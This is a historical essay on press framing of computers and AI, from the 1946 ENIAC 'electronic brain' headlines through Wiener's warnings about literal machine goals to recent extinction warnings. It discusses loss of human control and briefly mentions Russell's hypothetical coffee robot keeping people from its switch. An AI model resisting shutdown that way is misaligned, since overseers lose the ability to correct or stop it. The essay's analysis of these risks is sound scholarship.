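Newspapers called computers "electronic brains" from the 1940s onwards. The brain metaphor, which describes a computer as a brain or a thinking being, implies that the machine can do something people had thought only minds could do. Unlike a picture of the Terminator, the phrase does not suggest that the machine has a body or a wish to kill.

Describing a computer as a brain is an incomplete frame in Entman's terms. The rebellion frame supplies a problem, a culprit, a moral judgment and a remedy, but a headline about a "wonder brain" only describes the machine and leaves readers to decide whether it is good news. An artillery officer might expect better firing tables, while a bookkeeper might fear for his wages.

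The metaphor raises the question of who is in charge. A person's brain gives the orders, so a reader may wonder what role people have in running an electronic brain, without necessarily expecting it to revolt. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N.*, an essay on computers in film and television, describes the comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), in which a naval computer has a "cortex" and "grey matter". The computer never rebels, but the characters misuse it to beat a roulette wheel.

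### The ENIAC headlines of 1946

On 14 February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic calculator that the US War Department had paid for in secret. It weighed 30 tons and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. The mathematician Arthur Burks had it add 5,000 numbers, which it did within a second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to reach its target. People with desk calculators needed three days for the same calculation.

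In *ENIAC*, the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles about the ENIAC computer from 1946 and 1947. She coded the nouns in the headlines for the kind of object they made it out to be, the adjectives for its qualities and the verbs for what it supposedly did. The recurring nouns presented it as a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer, and the recurring adjectives described it as fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

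| How the headline presents ENIAC | Example | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | "Army's New Wonder Brain and Its Inventors" | Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Robot | "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours" | New York Journal-American |
| Fast and intelligent | "Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein" | Philadelphia Evening Bulletin |
| Humanlike | "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet" | New York Post |
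| Calculator or computer | "5000 Problems A Second Easy for Calculator" | Washington Post |

Martin doesn't report how many of the 48 articles fell into each category, so her study shows the range of descriptions better than their frequency. Of the 36 headlines she prints as examples, the largest group is the 11 listed under "calculator" or "computer", compared with 8 under "brain" and 5 under "robot", although a few of the 11 also mention a robot or a "mechanical Einstein". She found the clippings in court records from a patent dispute, among papers of the inventors John Mauchly and John Atanasoff, and assumed they were representative of the coverage.

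She coded headlines instead of full articles because many readers only scan headlines and miss the explanations and qualifications deep in the text. This is a sensible way to study what hurried readers saw, but it leaves out what the newspapers got right. The New York Journal-American, under its "Robot Brain" headline, reported a War Department caution that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. The Baltimore Sun said that Mauchly, ENIAC's co-inventor, took pains to make the same point.

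Single words can also mislead someone coding articles by frame. The Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", which looks like the rebellion frame. But the writer meant that the machine was a prodigy. The rest of the sentence praises it for doing in one step a calculation that would give a person countless headaches, and for avoiding the mistakes a person would make.

The photographs may have raised the question of control more directly than the headlines did. Newspapers passed over a group portrait of the eight men responsible for ENIAC and printed pictures of a huge room of wires and lights, with small figures walking inside. Martin thought the people seemed to be serving the machine, as in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*.

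Martin argues that this coverage shaped the public's view of computers for decades, first by raising expectations and then by causing disillusionment. She cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people still agreed with statements such as computers "can think like a human being thinks". Those answers match the headlines of 1946, but by 1963 Americans had also seen 17 years of films, cartoons, advertisements and faster computers, and no comparable group had missed the ENIAC stories. The headlines may have started the idea or expressed one that people would have reached anyway.

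### Hartree's letter to The Times

The British physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, published a plain account of it in Nature on 12 October 1946. According to Martin, this prompted an article in The Times on 1 November, headlined "An Electronic Brain". Hartree objected in a letter to the editor, which The Times printed on 7 November under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes his central point, that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" by their operators.

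The letter had little effect on usage. On 6 November a British government department had issued a press release about the computer that Alan Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory, with the phrase "new automatic brain" in its title. Two days after Hartree's letter appeared, a local paper, the Surrey Comet, talked to Turing and reported on "Britain's new electronic brain" in an article that *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces. In New Zealand, the Christchurch newspaper The Press, which had published Butler's letter on machines 83 years earlier, had already used the phrase in a headline. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946) reported a speech by Admiral Mountbatten, who spoke of a "revolution of the mind" and criticised scientists who disclaimed responsibility for what their inventions did.

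Hartree was correcting an admiral and a government department as well as the newspapers. He also had no short, familiar word to offer instead, since "computer" still usually meant a person who did calculations for a living. He had to repeat the phrase to object to it, and the headline above his letter repeated it too.

A computer carries out its instructions, but an operator who knows them may have no idea what they will produce. Burton E. Squires made this point in a July 1966 comment that the history blog post *the computer and invasion of privacy 7* (2020) reprints. He thought the remark that computers do only what they are told might be "essentially true" but was "practically false". He compared it to saying that a car won't take you anywhere you can't walk. A car is about 15 times faster than walking, he wrote, and a modern computer is about a million times faster than pencil and paper.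 Squires still insisted that a computer was a machine, not a living being, so one can accept his argument without believing in electronic brains. His argument shows that Hartree had ruled out a machine with purposes of its own, but not one that surprises the people who run it.

The dispute became heated in November 1946, when a newspaper printed a remark that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Martin credits the remark to Turing, but Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, contrasts it with Turing's plea for "fair play" for machines, which suggests that it came from Hartree's side. In June 1949 Hartree strengthened his case by quoting Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing thought it a mistake to take her words out of their historical context. By then a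 surgeon had raised another objection for him to answer.

### Jefferson, Turing and the sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man" in London on 9 June 1949. He said that nobody should call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. The Times reported the lecture and then asked Turing, who worked at Manchester University, for his view. Turing saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. He thought the comparison with sonnets a little unfair, because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

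Turing had made a claim about what machines could do, and had added a joke. Within days The Times published a letter from Illtyd Trethowan, a monk at Downside Abbey, who expected responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He added that people might have to guard against hostile machines, as the characters do in Butler's *Erewhon*. Trethowan himself had gone from the idea that a machine might think to the idea that it might be hostile, which neither Jefferson nor Turing had been arguing about.

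Jefferson's objection could reassure readers who feared that machines would replace the human spirit, but people can still lose control of a machine that writes bad sonnets.

The quarrel also affected how people later judged machine intelligence. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) points out that Turing was content with chess as a test until the second half of 1949, when Jefferson and the scholar Michael Polanyi demanded mastery of human language. Jefferson had also imagined putting a mechanical tortoise next to a real one, and expected the real one to expose the fake. In 1950 Turing published his test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. This suited the brain metaphor very well because the machine had to seem human, not just win a game as a chess program does.

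### The perceptron and Shakey

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that learns to recognise patterns by changing the strength of its internal connections. The demonstration ran on an ordinary IBM computer. After about 50 attempts, the program could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times, in "New Navy Device Learns by Doing" (1958), reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

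The newspaper attributed that list to the Navy, so the reporter didn't invent the extrapolation from marked cards to consciousness. Rosenblatt nevertheless blamed the press. In a 1962 book, he compared the reporters to happy bloodhounds and cited an Oklahoma headline that called his machine a Frankenstein monster. The perceptron's supposed ability to think had been enough for the headline writer to suggest that it would turn on its makers.

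In November 1970, Life magazine published "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", by the journalist Brad Darrach. Shakey, as its makers spelled it, was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It could plan a route through specially prepared rooms and push blocks around, but only slowly. The article quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and soon afterwards have incalculable powers.

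Minsky later denied having said this, and his statements from a few years earlier make the quotation look doubtful but not absurd. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Minsky's prediction that computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years. Asked in effect how soon a computer might hold a reasonable conversation, Minsky said perhaps in ten years, or in five with hard work, and never if researchers loafed. Life's version brought the date forward by about two decades and added the sudden escape from human understanding, which turned a forecast about ability into something close to a warning about loss of control. By 1978 no such machine had appeared, and critics could cite a prediction Minsky had disowned against everyone who made similar ones.

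### Did journalists invent the thinking machine?

Martin blames journalists for the idea of the thinking machine and says that computer scientists tried to correct it. Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore dispute this in *Imagining the thinking machine*. They studied Scientific American and the British New Scientist, two magazines in which researchers wrote for a wider readership, from 1950 to 1975. They chose around 100 articles from each for close reading, out of 1,240 in Scientific American and about 600 in New Scientist.

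Natale and Ballatore found that researchers used the brain metaphor freely. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who built mechanical tortoises, suggested in Scientific American that engineers had copied their own brains into their computers without realising it. The mathematician John Kemeny compared a normal human being to a universal machine, which can learn to do anything given enough time. Natale and Ballatore also noticed that writers treated the shortcomings of AI as problems that research would soon solve, so a failure could be taken as a sign of future success.

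Their most original argument is that disputes over claims about AI helped to spread the idea of a thinking machine, because controversy attracts attention and keeps the question in print. They compare this with parapsychology, which sceptics have helped to keep in the public eye. Hartree's and Jefferson's objections fit this account, since both gave newspapers a new reason to ask whether machines think.

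Natale and Ballatore call their method a content analysis, but they looked for themes rather than counting features by fixed rules, so they can't say how common each pattern was. The readers were also mostly scientists and engineers, so although the study shows that some of the experts used the metaphor themselves, it doesn't show how much of their language reached people who read only newspapers. Martin may still be right that journalists did most to spread the metaphor among those people.

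### The campaign for an obedient machine

At first, computer companies had reasons to like the awe their machines inspired. Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, insisted that the Mark I, a 1940s calculator, have a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make it look futuristic. As late as 1961, the president of Remington Rand, a rival firm, told a conference that one top American physicist with a new computer could reportedly out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

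Office workers took such boasts seriously. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the historian Charles Yood's research in IBM's archives, where he found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee to stop thinking because the company has an electronic brain for that. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), a computer dismisses a television network's entire research staff and the head of the network. IBM helped with the production, and the film ends with the machine assisting the researchers.

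According to Yood, the brain metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious, and the industry had to respond with a full-scale public relations campaign. Its representatives testified before Congress that the machines would not destroy jobs. Some evidence supported this claim. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that, of 2,800 employees affected by large computers at 20 companies, nine had lost their jobs. Yood points out that this figure understates the computers' effect on jobs, because some firms moved staff elsewhere or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

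The campaign's other message was that a computer is a tool that does only what people tell it. Burck's article gives a detailed version from Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program that learned to play checkers and consistently beat him. Samuel said that the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, and that people could in principle understand everything it did. He expected that programs would one day modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he said people would always have to show them how, so man, as the originator, would "necessarily be on top".

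Designing a machine doesn't guarantee that people can control it. Arthur Samuel wrote every rule in his checkers program and still couldn't beat it. Designing a machine may give people an advantage over it, but whether they can correct or stop it depends on other things, such as whether anyone is watching and how fast it acts.

Samuel allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, and Burck offered a reason not to worry. He reported an estimate that copying the brain would cost over $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a cost of $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the published estimate. The lower total doesn't mean an artificial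 brain was feasible in 1964, but the reassuring estimate evidently received little checking.

A more lasting weakness of the tool message was that it addressed only the fear of a machine with a will. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was already warning that literal obedience could itself be dangerous. Burck also described an article in Science by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who argued that people were handing decisions to computers without having worked out what they wanted from them. They worried that military systems would react so quickly that officers would have no time to make the judgements nominally left to them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Fortune's readers that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He thought the danger lay in giving social and military decisions to machines that didn't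 think as people do.

None of these warnings depends on computers being electronic brains, and saying that a computer "only does what it is told" does not answer them. Burck gave the warnings several paragraphs and admitted that they should make anyone pause. He also called them one-sided, and argued that companies that left their judgement to machines would lose to smarter competitors. But companies that take the time to check a machine's decisions could just as easily lose to faster ones.

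The industry presented the thinking machine as a myth, which gave later sceptics a ready answer to any warning about control. It is hard to tell how often this answer persuaded people, because the surveys of the period covered whether computers could think or were useful, but not whether people could lose control of an obedient machine.

### What Americans believed in 1963

The best early evidence on public opinion comes from Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied attitudes to technology for IBM. In May 1963 his survey asked a cross-section of the American public about computers in 3,000 personal interviews. He described the findings, without percentages, in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and published the full analysis in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970.

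Most people were fascinated by computers, though they had never seen one and knew about them from newspapers and television programmes such as election broadcasts. The dominant view was that computers were a "beneficial tool of man", useful to business, science and the space programme. Lee also found an uneasy belief in what he called an awesome thinking machine, a superbrain that could solve anything, made no mistakes and ran by itself. People who held this belief tended to agree that such machines were "strange and frightening" and that there was no limit to what they could do.

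Lee described the two beliefs as completely independent, meaning that a person's view on one doesn't help predict their view on the other. If, for example, 80 percent of people thought computers beneficial and 40 percent thought them awesome thinking machines, 32 percent would hold both beliefs, and unease would be as common among people who appreciated computers as among people who didn't. So the industry could have persuaded every American that computers were useful without making anyone less uneasy.

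Lee also found that the unease centred on machines that think, not on jobs. People felt that a machine able to out-think them made human beings less special. This seems to conflict with Yood's cartoons, in which workers fear for their jobs. The two sources may describe different groups, since Yood looked at offices that were installing computers and Lee at the whole population, most of whom had no computer near them. Lee's connection with IBM is a reason for some caution, because the company had an interest in hearing that automation was not the main worry. But he also told a trade audience that the industry's own enthusiasm might have encouraged the public's mistakes, a criticism unlikely to please IBM.

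Among educated people, unease was greatest in those who had the least contact with computers and almost absent in those who worked with them directly. Lee compared college graduates of similar background without technical training and found less unease among those who had some indirect contact with computing. Familiarity may have calmed them, as he suggested, but people who dislike computers may also avoid jobs that involve them. He doubted that the pattern would last once ordinary people could hold something like a conversation with a machine.

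Later surveys found other worries. Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) reported that Australians were concerned about job losses, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over their lives. In a survey published by the Government of Canada (1972), only 14 percent said that computers could think the way humans can, but 53 percent saw almost no limit to what computers could do, and 35 percent felt that computers could make some important decisions better than people. Many of those Canadians evidently rejected the idea of the computer as an electronic brain but were still willing to let it make decisions.

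## Scientists who warn and experts who reply

Reporters who covered Norbert Wiener's warnings often wrote mostly about Wiener himself. His life was much easier to write about than his argument that an obedient machine could be dangerous, which was hard to put in a headline. He had entered university at eleven and earned a doctorate at eighteen, and in middle age he publicly refused to help build missiles.

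These stories focus on the speaker's standing. The lone-authority frame presents a warning as the act of one remarkable person, who may come across as a genius, a penitent or a crank. The quarrel frame sets a worried expert against an unworried one and makes their disagreement the story. Readers can't check the reasoning behind a warning if they learn only that a great mathematician is frightened of computers. Quoting one expert on each side may give them both arguments, but it doesn't show whether the profession is split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

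Journalists have good reason to mention a source's credentials. Most readers can't assess a proof or a computer program, so asking who vouches for a claim is often the best they can do. But it becomes a problem when a journalist reports the credentials instead of the claim, because the same credentials would support anything else that person said.

### Wiener's letter of 1947

After the war, an engineer asked Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government, to use in a guided missile project. According to Triclot, the engineer worked for Boeing. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki a scientist could no longer treat sharing information as an innocent act. He wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people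 they trusted least, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians. He admitted that his protest was a formality, since the engineer could get the paper elsewhere.

This was a warning about misuse. Wiener did not mention thinking machines, and he expected the missiles to do what their owners wanted.

The Atlantic's editor introduced Wiener's letter by mentioning his birthplace, his father's post at Harvard and his part in winning the war, and called his indignation typical of many American scientists. James Fenwick, a columnist for the socialist paper Labor Action, thought it was exceptional. In *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) praised "an honest and courageous man" and complained of cowardice among American intellectuals. A week later he added that most scientists seemed content with their new prestige and higher salaries. Readers of the two publications therefore got opposite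 impressions of how many scientists agreed with Wiener, and neither the editor nor Fenwick gave any figures. Fenwick also conceded that Wiener's refusal was of limited use, and that critics with lower moral standards but more consistent logic had attacked it successfully.

The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that the letter made Wiener as famous at 52 as he had been as a child prodigy. Three years later, The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) said that Wiener had become "so terrified" by the possibilities of his war work that he refused to speak at a Harvard symposium on computers. Wiener doesn't sound terrified in the letter, which is angry and carefully argued. His objection was moral, but a frightened genius makes a better character, and readers can sympathise with his fear without considering his reasons.

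### How the press described him

Newspapers had been writing about Wiener since he was a boy. In Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*, his biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman describe a 1906 New York World page headed "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World". A much later newspaper story, which the blog Afflictor reposted, still called him the "bearded former boy prodigy" and reported his forecast that robot factories would take over routine production within 10 or 20 years.

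Time's *In Man's Image*, a December 1948 review of Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, said that he often "stops in a cold sweat" to look a few years ahead. Time then quoted his argument fairly. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, he argued, and the next would devalue the human brain for simple decisions, leaving people of modest ability with nothing to sell. Readers got his reasons, although Time had introduced them as something like a symptom.

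Wiener supplied some of the vivid language himself. In *The Thinking Machine*, a *Time* cover story from January 1950, he said that computers could suffer from psychiatric troubles when unruly memories spread through them like fixations. He suggested treating them with rest, electric shocks (a higher voltage in the tubes) or a lobotomy (disconnecting part of the machine). Some engineers scoffed at this "picturesque talk", though an IBM engineer told the magazine that his computer hated to wake up in the morning.

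The same article in Time gave a rough summary of opinion in the field, reporting that nearly all the people who worked on computers worried about the effect on society but most were less pessimistic than Wiener. A month later The Saturday Evening Post told its readers that the men who built the machines did not share such terrors. It printed three portraits. According to the captions, Howard Aiken of Harvard was infuriated by any suggestion that a computer could think, Wiener found a startling similarity between computers and the brain, and IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, offered reassurance that machines would not replace scientists. The portraits fit the quarrel frame, and their captions left out the worry about society that, according to Time, most of Wiener's colleagues shared with him.

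When Time published *Come the Revolution*, Wiener had risen from a "longhair" to a prophet whom businessmen took seriously. At a management dinner he gave what the magazine called his "standard warning" about unemployment. People had earlier dismissed him as an alarmist for it, but other speakers now supported it with figures. Luther Gulick, the president of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that machines could replace 78.4 percent of the workers in factories with more than 100 employees, and that about 7.5 million people would lose their jobs within ten years. An executive of the computer maker Remington Rand replied that his company had not created a Frankenstein monster, though nobody at the dinner seems to have said it had. He also made the relevant argument that society had always accepted new tools gradually, but he put the rebellion frame first.

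In 1949, the New York Times asked Wiener for an essay on the future of machines, and an editor sent back two drafts. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), one of his clearest explanations, went unpublished until an independent scholar found it in an archive in December 2012. The cause seems to have been confusion over combining the drafts, not disapproval. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives the essay's central prediction, that machines will do what people actually ask, even when people should have asked for something else. Readers of the time had more chances to learn that Wiener had been a prodigy than to learn what he meant.

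### Literal goals and slow people

Wiener gave the full argument in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which *Science* published in May 1960. He begins *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) by entirely rejecting a belief he attributes to the man in the street. The belief is that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so they can always step in and change its course.

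His example is a checkers program. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also reviews past games, finds the weights that would have best matched the wins, and uses those in later play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it can beat the person who programmed it. The programmer chose the factors but not the final weights, and so can't fully foresee how the machine will play.

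Wiener writes that people may eventually work out why a machine did something, but that this may take longer than the task itself. Their criticism then comes too late to matter, as when a driver sees a wall but brakes only after hitting it. People need both the power to intervene and the knowledge that they should. Wiener compares people without that knowledge to a patient who has sound muscles but can't stand up because his nerves don't report the position of his legs.

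The danger grows when the machine has a literal goal. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could switch the factory off at any time but doesn't know that it needs to stop. Suppose it makes 50,000 more bottles a week than anyone will buy. After 26 weeks, the owner has 1.3 million spare bottles. The damage is the rate of harm multiplied by the delay before correction, so a system that worked 1,000 times as fast would do the same damage in about four and a half hours.

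Wiener's gravest case is nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine could win on points while the country is destroyed. He concludes that when people can't interfere in time, they must be sure the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

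None of this requires a machine smarter than its makers. In an interview a month before he died in 1964, partly reproduced in Ironic Sans' *Norbert Wiener's Magazines*, Wiener said that machines would not learn more than people "for a long time, if ever". But he made his article easy to misread by citing Butler's prediction that machines would dominate mankind and comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who ran their Roman masters' affairs. He also gave little practical advice. He asked scientists to use their imagination, but did not propose a test, a rule or anyone to enforce one.

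### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, reproduces the core of his argument, which has six premises.

| Samuel's premise | Wiener's position |
|---|---|
| A machine is not a genie and does not work by magic | He agrees, and uses the genie to illustrate literal obedience |
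| It has no will | His argument does not need one |
| Nothing comes out that nobody put in, apart from malfunctions | He rejects this at the start of his article |
| Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules | He can accept this, and finds danger in what follows |
| It can do nothing new until someone has told it how to proceed | He can accept this too, since such instructions may have unforeseen results |
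| Anyone who disagrees believes in magic, or believes that the human will is an illusion | He believes people can write rules without foreseeing the results |

The first two premises are sound, but they refute the rebellion frame rather than Wiener. Samuel and Wiener even agreed that the danger did not come from a machine's will. In draft comments on an earlier paper, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the danger was not an independent will in the machine but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities".

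The claim that a machine's output contains only what people put in has the same weakness as Hartree's letter to The Times. A machine can follow its instructions and still surprise the people who wrote them, so writing the instructions doesn't by itself let them prevent a result. In the abstract of his own paper on checkers, Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours, although he had given it only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors whose correct weights were unknown.

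The real disagreement is about the intentions a machine derives by following rules. Samuel thought these posed no danger because they could be traced back to the programmer. In the bottle factory, however, "keep the line running in July" follows from "maximise output", and it ruins the owner. Russell's coffee robot would also be acting on a derived intention when it keeps people away from its switch.

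His last premise offers a choice between magic and the view that people are as mechanical as machines. Some of his colleagues readily accepted the second option. Burck reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, thought a person was no more or less determinate than a computer. One can reject the dilemma without going that far, because people can follow the rules of a tax law exactly and still produce something its author never imagined.

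Samuel's argument does establish that if machines carry out human instructions, people can't excuse a disaster by blaming the machine. In 1981 he was still complaining about writers "flaying the computer for man's failings". But in the same piece he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Like Asimov's "complex", the phrase describes a disagreement as a psychological problem. None of the six premises is about speed, which was half of Wiener's case.

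### The dispute in the newspapers

Two surviving headlines suggest how much of this reached the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a clipping about Wiener headed "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a 1960 page headed "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". The first headline calls the machines evil, although Wiener worried that they would follow instructions too literally. The second denies that machines will take over and offers the experts' employment at IBM as the reason to believe them. A reader could follow the whole dispute through headlines like these without learning about the bottle factory.

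Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past fears of technology and is unsympathetic to them, says that reporters treated Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler and that the exchange made him look like a conscientious giant facing a company man. Two headlines and a hostile summary show that both the lone-authority frame and the quarrel frame were in use by 1960, but not what most newspapers did.

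Samuel meanwhile gained standing of his own. The abstract of his *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and two years later Burck wrote in Fortune that Samuel stood close to the centre of his field. Burck placed "conservative extremists" on one side, "optimistic extremists" on the other and moderates in between. He never said how many researchers belonged to each group, so his placement of the centre reflected his own judgment. He did not name Wiener.

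### Later warnings and their headlines

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be worse than nuclear weapons, because small groups could use them and their products could copy themselves. Like Wiener, he asked scientists to give up some lines of research. The Washington Post reported this under the headline "From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction". In the best-known reply, John Seely Brown of Xerox and the researcher Paul Duguid said that Joy had predicted changes in technology but assumed that society would stay the same. They argued that laws, markets and public protest also decide what people build, an objection that Joy's knowledge of computers did not help him answer.

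Stephen Hawking's lack of expertise was more obvious. In December 2014 he told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race, because it could redesign itself faster than people evolve. The BBC's headline, "Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind", dropped the word "full", so a claim about a hypothetical machine seemed to cover every product then called AI. Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot, replied in the same article that people would stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time. Critics often pointed out that Hawking was a physicist. That was a fair reason to give his opinion less weight, but it had no bearing on whether his argument about self-improvement was sound.

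In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Reuters reported it as "Elon Musk and others urge AI pause". The others included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who knew far more about AI than Musk did. Because Reuters named only Musk, a reader's opinion of the letter could depend on their opinion of him. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the main practical objection, that nobody could stop every team from building larger models unless governments intervened.

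Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no reasons and proposed no measures, which is probably why several hundred people who disagreed about much else could sign. The New York Times headline was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The first two signatories, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not run AI companies, but the phrase "industry leaders" drew attention to the executives and so to their commercial motives. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such risks to materialise. He was disputing the timing, though the signatories had given no date.

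Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, had already made news by leaving Google at 75. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times ran the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". He warned that machines might become more intelligent than people much sooner than the 30 to 50 years he had once expected, and that nobody knew how to control them. The story presented him as a repentant inventor, and he corrected part of it the same day. He wrote that he had left so he could speak about the dangers without having to consider how it affected Google, not so he could criticise the company. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He thought people were projecting human ambitions onto machines.

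Unlike an argument that has been sound for years, a departure gives editors an event to report on a particular day, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did again in 2026.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humanity with anything like present methods, it will pursue goals nobody intended and everyone will die. They conclude that governments should stop the attempt. The New York Times headed its profile of Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". He has no degree and has never built a leading AI system, so the lone authority in this case was an outsider, and his oddity was part of the story. Clara Collier made a more useful objection in the magazine Asterisk, arguing that the case relied on a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelming ones, which Yudkowsky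 and Soares hardly defended. If progress is gradual, people may be able to correct their mistakes on systems that can't yet kill them.

### Does building something help a person forecast it?

It is reasonable to expect the person who built a system to understand it, and for some questions that expectation is right. A builder can explain how the system works, which failures have already happened and whether a proposed safeguard would have any effect. Wiener's point about learned weights was this kind of claim, and anyone with a checkers program could test it.

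Forecasting a catastrophe takes more than technical knowledge of AI. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that developers will build a system much more capable than people, a 50 percent chance that it would then pursue something they did not intend, a 50 percent chance that nobody would correct it in time, and a 20 percent chance that the result would be a permanent disaster. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 percent. People who build AI learn most about the second number and something about the first. The last two depend heavily on managers, armies and governments. If the last number is 40 percent, the overall chance doubles to 8 percent, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help much in choosing between 20 and 40 percent.

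Individual builders' predictions have a mixed record. According to Burck, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by the prediction in 1964. It took forty years. Some of Wiener's friends expected a program to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, just inside the range. Wiener declined to guess because he was not a chess expert.

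Samuel noted that Wiener had expected automatic factories too soon, while doubting that machines would soon transcribe speech or translate languages without human help. According to Burck, Samuel himself forecast that in about twenty years businessmen might discuss their problems with computers almost as they did with employees, but it took closer to sixty.

Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they did. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists years later, and in 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing. He also came to think that general intelligence would arrive sooner than he had predicted. Such errors are a reason to distrust the dates AI builders predict, which may be too early or too late, but they don't show that the danger is smaller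 than the builders think.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that the experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. They were forecasting politics and economics, so the result may not apply to technology, but it suggests that editors choose forecasters for qualities other than accuracy, such as confidence.

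Journalists' choice of whom to quote can also mislead readers about what most researchers think. If only 1 percent of 5,000 researchers were alarmed, newspapers would still have 50 worried scientists to quote, enough for years of coverage. A similar number of unworried researchers could supply the replies. Readers would need a survey to know which group is typical.

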